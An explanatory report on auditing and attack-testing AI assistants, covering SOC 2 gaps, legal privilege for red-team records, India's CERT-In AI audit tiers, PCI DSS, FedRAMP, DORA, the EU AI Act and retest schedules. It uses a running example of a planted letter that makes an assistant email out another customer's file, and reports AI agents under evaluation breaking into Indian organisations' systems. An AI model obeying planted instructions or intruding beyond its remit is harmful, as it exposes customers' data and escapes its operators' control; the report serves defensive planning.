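The customer who wanted to know about hidden instructions probably won't find the answer in the company's SOC 2 report. That report covers the auditor's own tests and doesn't normally include the penetration testers' report. The customer may see only a line such as "Inspected the annual penetration test report. No deviations noted." A SOC 3 report, which companies often publish on their websites, includes the auditor's opinion on whether the controls operated effectively but doesn't describe the tests or their results in detail.

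A missing control is especially easy to overlook. CertPro's *Common SOC 2 Audit Exceptions and How to Avoid Them* explains that the table entry for a deviation normally states what the control should do, what the auditor tested, what went wrong and how the company responded. A control that never existed has no entry, so unless the auditor qualifies the opinion, the report may not mention the problem anywhere.

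The customer should also check who wrote each explanation. According to Pivot Point Security, a company can respond to deviations in a final section that the auditor's report doesn't cover. If the company writes there that it has fixed the assistant, the customer has only the company's word for it.

The customer therefore has to ask for the attack test separately. Provecore suggests that companies show potential customers a redacted report and a letter confirming a successful retest. A company has good reason to remove some details, because the full text of the malicious letter might work against other companies' assistants, or against its own after a model update. But it shouldn't remove the scope, dates, model version, number of attempts, severity of the findings or state of the repairs.

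The customer can ask the testing firm to confirm the summary, since the company may have edited it. A large customer might also be able to read the full report on a shared screen without keeping a copy. If the company offers only a statement that it passed a penetration test, the customer still knows almost nothing about the assistant's security.

### Test findings in lawsuits

Companies sometimes hesitate to put findings in writing because an opponent could later use them in court. If a thief steals customer files in April with a letter like the one from the February test, the customers' lawyers will ask what the company knew in March. A record showing that the company ignored a warning would be very damaging.

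*Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, discusses how US companies can use attorney-client privilege to protect such records. Privilege allows a client to keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if their purpose was to get or give legal advice. The authors work for a law firm that advises on AI, so they have a commercial interest in involving lawyers. They wrote the article before President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI in January 2025, so companies should check for newer law.

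When Eichen and colleagues wrote, no court had ruled directly on privilege for AI red teaming. They thought privilege would probably apply if a lawyer directed the test to give legal advice and the company kept the results confidential. Most courts look at the main purpose of a communication, so including a lawyer in routine security work isn't enough. After its data breach, the retailer Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another under outside lawyers. The court treated the second as privileged because Target had kept the two apart. Eichen and colleagues recommend a similar separation for red teaming, ideally with different testers.

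The company in this example would probably struggle to claim privilege over its February test, because it ran the test to answer a customer's security question and the managing director, rather than a lawyer, commissioned it. Even if privilege protected the report, it wouldn't cover the facts, so the other side's lawyers could still ask an employee under oath whether a letter could make the assistant send out another customer's file.

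Privilege is also hard to combine with an audit. Sharing a privileged report with an outsider who has no common legal interest can end the protection, sometimes for related documents too. Outside auditors and customers would probably count as such outsiders. Eichen and colleagues warn that sharing even a summary can end the protection, particularly if a company shares favourable results and withholds the rest. But if the company withholds the report to protect it, the auditor may not have enough evidence to form an opinion.

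A company that wants to use a test as audit evidence should therefore assume that an opponent may read the report. It can still ask lawyers for separate, confidential advice, for instance on whether it has to notify customers. It should still keep good records. Eichen and colleagues note that a company is particularly exposed if it tested a system but can't show that it acted on the results. The dated records of repairs and retests that the auditor needs would help the company show this.

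## Choosing the mix of audits and attack tests, and when to repeat them

By the end of March 2027, the company with the invented assistant has a clean audit report and the results of an attack test that found a serious weakness. It can't pay for every check a customer might like, so it has to decide which ones this assistant needs and how often to repeat them. Regulators have answered the same question for card payments, government cloud services and banks, and India's cyber security agency has now proposed an answer for AI.

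### India's four risk tiers

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) published its 107-page AI Security Auditing Guidelines on 4 November 2026 and links to them from its *Advisories* page. The guidelines cover AI systems that organisations build, buy or run in India, and foreign systems that process Indian data or serve Indian users. They still apply if an organisation rents its model from a developer, as the company in the example does.

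Legal 500's *CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026), an article that also advertises compliance software, describes how an organisation scores each AI system from one to four on eight factors, including how serious the harm could be, how much the system does on its own, how sensitive its data is, how many people it affects, how exposed it is, whether anyone can undo the harm, and how well anyone can assess the system. The combined score puts the system in one of four tiers.

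| Tier | Main checks |
|---|---|
| 1 (low) | A self-assessment or a basic internal review |
| 2 (moderate) | More formal documentation, and an independent audit at least once a year by a firm on CERT-In's approved list |
| 3 (high) | A fuller assessment of risks and impacts, an independent audit and security testing |
| 4 (critical) | The most intensive checks, including continuous monitoring and a red-team exercise every year |

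The organisation scores the risk before taking its controls into account, so it can't move an assistant to a lower tier just because it has bought a filter. It also can't use missing information as a reason for a low score. Some features raise the tier whatever the total score, such as privileged access to production systems, or having no reliable way to stop the system, roll it back or put it into a safe state.

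Before the repairs in March, the invented assistant could read 5,000 customer files and email anyone, and any customer could submit text for it to read. It would score high on sensitive data, exposure and reversibility, the last because nobody can recall a stolen file. Its autonomy score would be lower because an employee starts each task. The administrator could switch off the email tool, but an auditor might well treat the account's wide access to live files as privileged. Tier 3 seems right, so the assistant needs both an independent audit and security testing. The March repairs arguably lower the risk itself, which a filter would not do, because they removed some of what the assistant can do.

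The method is weakest where organisations rate themselves. In *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth*, an opinion piece in The Quint, the cybersecurity specialist Subimal Bhattacharjee points out that an auditor's higher rating overrides the organisation's own, but an outside auditor may never see a system that its owner rates as low. He suggests that CERT-In check a sample of low ratings. A customer can check a supplier's rating by asking for the score sheet.

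The guidelines divide an audit into nine areas, from governance and data privacy to fairness and suppliers. Press accounts differ on which of these apply to low-risk systems. The Quint reports that only the governance and security parts are required, whereas Aryan (2026), in *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms*, reports that all nine apply at every tier.

Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* reports that the guidelines also require a fresh audit within three months if the auditors find two or more critical problems or give an unsatisfactory opinion. Counting problems is a crude measure, because the malicious letter was only one problem and it exposed every customer's file.

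### The guidelines' uncertain legal force

The guidelines often use mandatory language, but they don't cite a legal provision, a start date or a penalty. Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* describes them as binding only on the auditors CERT-In has approved. An official told the newspaper that any move to make them law was a separate matter.

CERT-In's general audit rules, from July 2025, have a firmer basis. CERT-In (2025) sets out its authority under section 70B of India's Information Technology Act, and Legal 500 quotes a statement that the rules bind both approved auditors and the organisations they cover. According to an earlier article by Aryan, *Cert-In makes annual cybersecurity audit mandatory for companies*, the rules require a third-party audit, including penetration testing, at least once a year and after every major change. An Indian company that runs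 an AI assistant may therefore already need both audits and attack tests under these older rules, whatever happens to the new ones.

Sector regulators can also set deadlines. India's insurance regulator, for example, requires annual penetration tests and repair of high-risk gaps within a month (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*).

Even a binding rule may achieve little if nobody enforces it. Since 2022, CERT-In has required organisations to report certain incidents within six hours. The Quint cites official replies from early 2023 showing that only 15 organisations had met the deadline.

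### Rules for card payments, government clouds and banks

Three older sets of rules require both controls and attack tests. PCI DSS is the card industry's standard for organisations that handle card payments. FedRAMP is the US government's approval programme for cloud services. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025.

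| Rules | Checks on controls | Attack tests | Who attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | A yearly assessment, with outside scans every quarter for many firms | Penetration tests from inside and outside every 12 months and after any significant change, with a retest of repaired flaws | An outside firm, or qualified staff who are independent of the team that runs the system |
| FedRAMP (its established "Rev 5" process) | A yearly assessment of selected controls | A yearly penetration test along set routes, including from one customer's account to another's | An accredited independent assessor |
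| DORA | Supervision of how the firm manages technology risk, and yearly tests of systems that support critical functions | For firms that the authorities select, a threat-led test of live systems at least every three years | Outside testers, at least for every third test |

In a threat-led test, specialists first study which attackers are likely to target the bank being tested and how they work. A red team then imitates those attackers for at least twelve weeks, and only a small group inside the bank knows about the test. Afterwards, the red team and the bank's defenders review the test together. The method gives good evidence of how well the bank detects attacks, but it takes months and suits firms with a large security department.

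The company can use part of each set of rules. The card standard's rule about significant changes would have required a test when the assistant first got its email tool, if someone had recognised that change as significant. FedRAMP's customer-to-customer route almost exactly matches how the letter worked. The company can also test in secret on the live system, as in DORA's tests, but on a much smaller scale.

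None of the three was designed around language models. A tester could follow the customer-to-customer route by tampering with web requests, without ever writing a letter to the assistant. The company itself therefore has to add prompt injection to the scope.

### The EU AI Act and AIUC-1

The EU AI Act has separate security rules for high-risk systems and for the largest general-purpose models. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, their protections must address both attacks on training data and inputs designed to make a model make mistakes.

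Article 15 is close to a resistance claim but doesn't specify an attacker, so a developer has to supply the threat model before anyone can test it. The article was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Developers should check which dates are in force before planning around them. An assistant that only looks up customer files probably isn't high-risk, but one that decided who gets a loan would be.

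Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Their developers must evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

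Article 55 specifies attack tests for the model's behaviour, but not how to verify that the weights are protected. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, fills part of this gap. Under its security commitments, a developer states which attackers its protections should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The measures it lists include red-teaming, outside security reviews where the developer lacks the expertise, and rewards for people who report flaws. For the company in the example, all of this is evidence about its supplier, not its own assistant.

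AIUC-1, the private standard for AI agents, addresses the company's problem more directly because it covers the agent as a customer would use it. Its certificate lasts a year, but the company has to repeat the technical tests at least every quarter to keep it. Quarterly testing suits a product whose model may change several times a year.

### Four assurance levels for the largest developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for developers of the most capable models. The levels differ in how much an auditor verifies directly rather than takes on trust.

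| Level | Time and access | Methods | What could still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through its programming interface, some internal information | Tests for dangerous capabilities, limited red-teaming, a few interviews | Practice that differs from the documents, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
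| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to systems, samples of logs, staff across several departments | Extensive red-teaming, repeats of the company's own tests, checks that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Tampered monitoring tools or hardware, and collusion | Several million dollars a year |
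| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams | Unannounced inspections, hardware checks, red-teaming of the verification tools themselves | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper acknowledges that its cost estimates are loose. In January 2026 its authors considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought the higher levels might be ready in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier model developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

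This scheme includes attack testing in audits at every level, whereas SOC 2 leaves it optional. That seems right for these companies, because an auditor who reads a developer's safety documents but never tries to get past the safeguards has to take the developer's word that they work. In the sample conclusion for AAL-1, the auditors found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability within a three-week evaluation. That wording is suitably modest and shows readers how long the auditors looked. However, the proposal would bring business to some of the co-authors' employers, including AIUC.

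The company can't commission an audit of the developer of its model, but it can ask which level any outside assessment would match, when it took place and which model version it covered. An AAL-1 assessment would reveal little about how the developer handles the company's customer files.

There is also no agreed way to do such audits yet, so two competent auditors could examine the same developer and check quite different things. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted want new protocols and tools to "systematically audit and verify the security of AI companies and systems". Another of the paper's priorities is technical standards with measurable security baselines. Some of its authors sell such assessments, but the field does still lack both the tools and the baselines.

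### What the leading developers have promised

Of the security policies published by three leading developers, the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy combined audits and attack tests most clearly. For models that needed its third level of protection, the company expected an audit of a sample of controls to see whether they worked, and periodic, broad tests by independent expert red teams. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so a customer should ask whether both checks still apply.

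OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) provides for third-party auditors to validate security controls regularly once a model reaches the "High" capability threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) instead recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, based on levels that RAND developed. Outsiders still need an audit or an attack test to find out whether the company has reached the recommended level.

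The companies set these policies themselves and can usually change them. All three have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives the Commission commitments to hold them to. None of the promises guarantees that a customer will see the results. Customers could usefully ask a model developer for the date and scope of its latest independent red-team test, the kind of attacker the team imitated, and the number of serious findings still open.

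### Keeping the auditor independent

India's 2025 rules address the most direct incentive for an auditor to please the client. According to Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence*, the auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's outcome or on the submission or approval of a report that closes the findings.

A fixed fee doesn't remove the auditor's wish to be hired again next year, so Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms would keep a developer from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The paper also proposes a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

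Payment by a third party is the strongest of these measures, but it requires a body to collect the money and choose the auditor, and none exists for AI. A small company can take simpler steps instead, such as agreeing the fee before the work starts, hiring testers who sell it nothing else, and changing testers every year or two. A new team brings different habits, and the overlap between its findings and the old team's gives a rough idea of how many flaws both have missed.

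### When to repeat the checks

A fixed schedule suits things that change slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest deep assessments once or twice a year for matters such as governance, reviews after events such as a new release, and automated monitoring for settings that can change at any time. They also want a certificate to lapse or drop a level when a condition it depends on, such as the model version, changes.

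They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how big a change has to be before it requires a new test. For an assistant, a workable rule is to test again when a change affects which model reads the text, whose text it reads, or what the assistant can see or do. Loosening a filter meets this rule even though it may look like a minor change of settings, while changing the colour of the chat window does not.

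| Trigger | Check on controls | Attack test |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | Who approved it, and whether the developer's handling of data has changed | All saved attack letters, plus new ones, since another model may fall for different wording |
| New tool | Whether its permissions match the task and the logs record its use | Hidden instructions that misuse the tool, alone and together with the older tools |
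| Wider permission | Who asked for it, and why a narrower one wouldn't do | Attempts to reach the newly available data from an ordinary customer's account |
| New data source | Who can write to it, and whether encryption and deletion cover the copies | Instructions planted in the new source |
| Incident, here or in a similar product | Which control failed, and where else the company relies on it | The same attack and variants of it, with a check on whether an alert appears |

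The developer of a rented model may change it without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice of changes. The company renting the model should also choose a fixed version if the developer offers one.

Incidents can trigger a new test only if someone notices them. In October 2026, CERT-In warned that AI agents under evaluation had broken into systems at Indian organisations. The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* reports that in one case the agents found passwords stored as plain text. The agents' models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Quint, none of the victims noticed the intrusions until the model providers told them. A company that plans to retest after incidents should first check whether its analysts would detect one.

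Some weaknesses appear without any change that the company knows of, for example when attackers invent a new method. Only regular tests can find these. Suppose a weakness appears at a random moment, tests take place every *T* months, and each test finds the weakness with probability *d*, independently of the others. The next test is *T*/2 months away on average. The expected number of tests that miss the weakness before one finds it is 1/*d* − 1, and each miss adds *T* months. The average time until discovery is therefore

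*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

If a company runs one test a year, and each test has a 60% chance of finding the weakness, the average time to find it is 14 months. Running the same test every quarter cuts the average to three and a half months. Four tests cost more than one, so the company might make each of them shorter. If each short test had only a 30% chance of finding the weakness, the average would still be eight and a half months. The yearly test would be faster on average only if that chance fell below about 19%.

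The assumption that repeated tests are independent matters a great deal. If a short test leaves out the upload page, repeating it every quarter will never find a flaw there. The best arrangement is probably one thorough test a year with shorter ones in between, each aimed at something different.

### Costs for a small company

CERT-In's guidelines let small firms and start-ups use a simplified assessment for low-risk systems but, according to Hindustan Times, make no exceptions at the high and critical tiers. This is fair to customers, who lose just as much when a small firm leaks their files, but a firm with ten employees may struggle to afford both an independent audit and an attack test.

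According to figures quoted in The Quint, the average breach in India costs 255 million rupees, and red-teaming and penetration testing reduce that by 24.7 million. If a company has a 5% chance of a breach in a year, the expected saving is about 1.2 million rupees, so by this rough estimate a more expensive test isn't worth the money. The estimate could be too high, because a small firm's breach would probably cost much less than the average, and firms that pay for tests may be better prepared in other ways. It could also be too low, because it leaves out the harm to customers and the main purpose of testing, which is to prevent breaches altogether.

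Bhattacharjee proposes vouchers for small firms, and supplier-level audits so that a thousand firms using the same chatbot don't each have to commission a review. Shared audits make sense for what the firms have in common, such as the model and its hosting, but they can't cover what each firm adds. For example, if a firm connects the chatbot to its customer files and gives it an email tool, the supplier's audit doesn't cover those permissions.

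A firm with very little money should start by removing permissions, because it doesn't have to test tools that the assistant doesn't have. Its own staff can then check its list of accounts and try a collection of known attack letters on a test copy. If money is left, the firm is likely to learn more about hidden instructions from a week of an outside tester's work on the finished application than from a general certificate, though a large customer may still insist on the certificate.

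### A year's schedule for the invented assistant

The company treats its assistant as a high-risk system. The schedule covers the audit year from October 2027 to September 2028 and puts the main attack test at the start, so that any weakness it finds doesn't go unfixed for most of the period.

| When | Checks on controls | Attack tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | A program compares the assistant's permissions, email limits and model version with the approved list, and reports any difference | None |
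| Every month | The administrator reads suppliers' notices of changes | A program tries the letter from February 2027, its variants and other known attacks on the test copy |
| Every quarter | Managers review who and what can read customer files, including the assistant's own account | A tester repeats a known attack in production with dummy data, without warning the analysts |
| October | The company and the auditor agree the scope, which includes the assistant, its search index and its logs | Two outside testers attack the application for four weeks, the last of them in production |
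| November | The auditor receives the full test report | The testers retest every repair and try variants |
| January, April and July | The auditor samples access grants and alerts from the past quarter | One outside tester spends a week on whatever has changed, or on a part that the October test neglected |
| May | The company restores a backup as a trial, and follows several deletion requests through every store and supplier | None |
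| August | Someone outside the assistant's team repeats the risk scoring and updates the threat model | The testers suggest new attack routes for the October test |
| Before any change listed as a trigger | A manager approves the change and records the reason | The matching attack test, on the copy first |

The outside testers need eight person-weeks in October and three more during the year, plus time for retests and unexpected changes. An assistant that could only search public brochures would need far less testing, perhaps the monthly automated run and an internal review.

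The company also has to keep its logs for longer than CERT-In's minimum of 180 days. Otherwise, the logs of an attack in late October 2027 could be deleted by the end of April 2028, months before the auditor finishes the year's work. Keeping the logs for fifteen months would give the auditor enough time to compare them with the testers' report.

The schedule leaves out a red-team test of the whole organisation. If the company wants to support its claim about a lone outsider, it could run such a test every three years, as DORA requires of selected banks, and cover part of the cost from that year's October budget. It should still keep a few days of that budget for testing the assistant itself.
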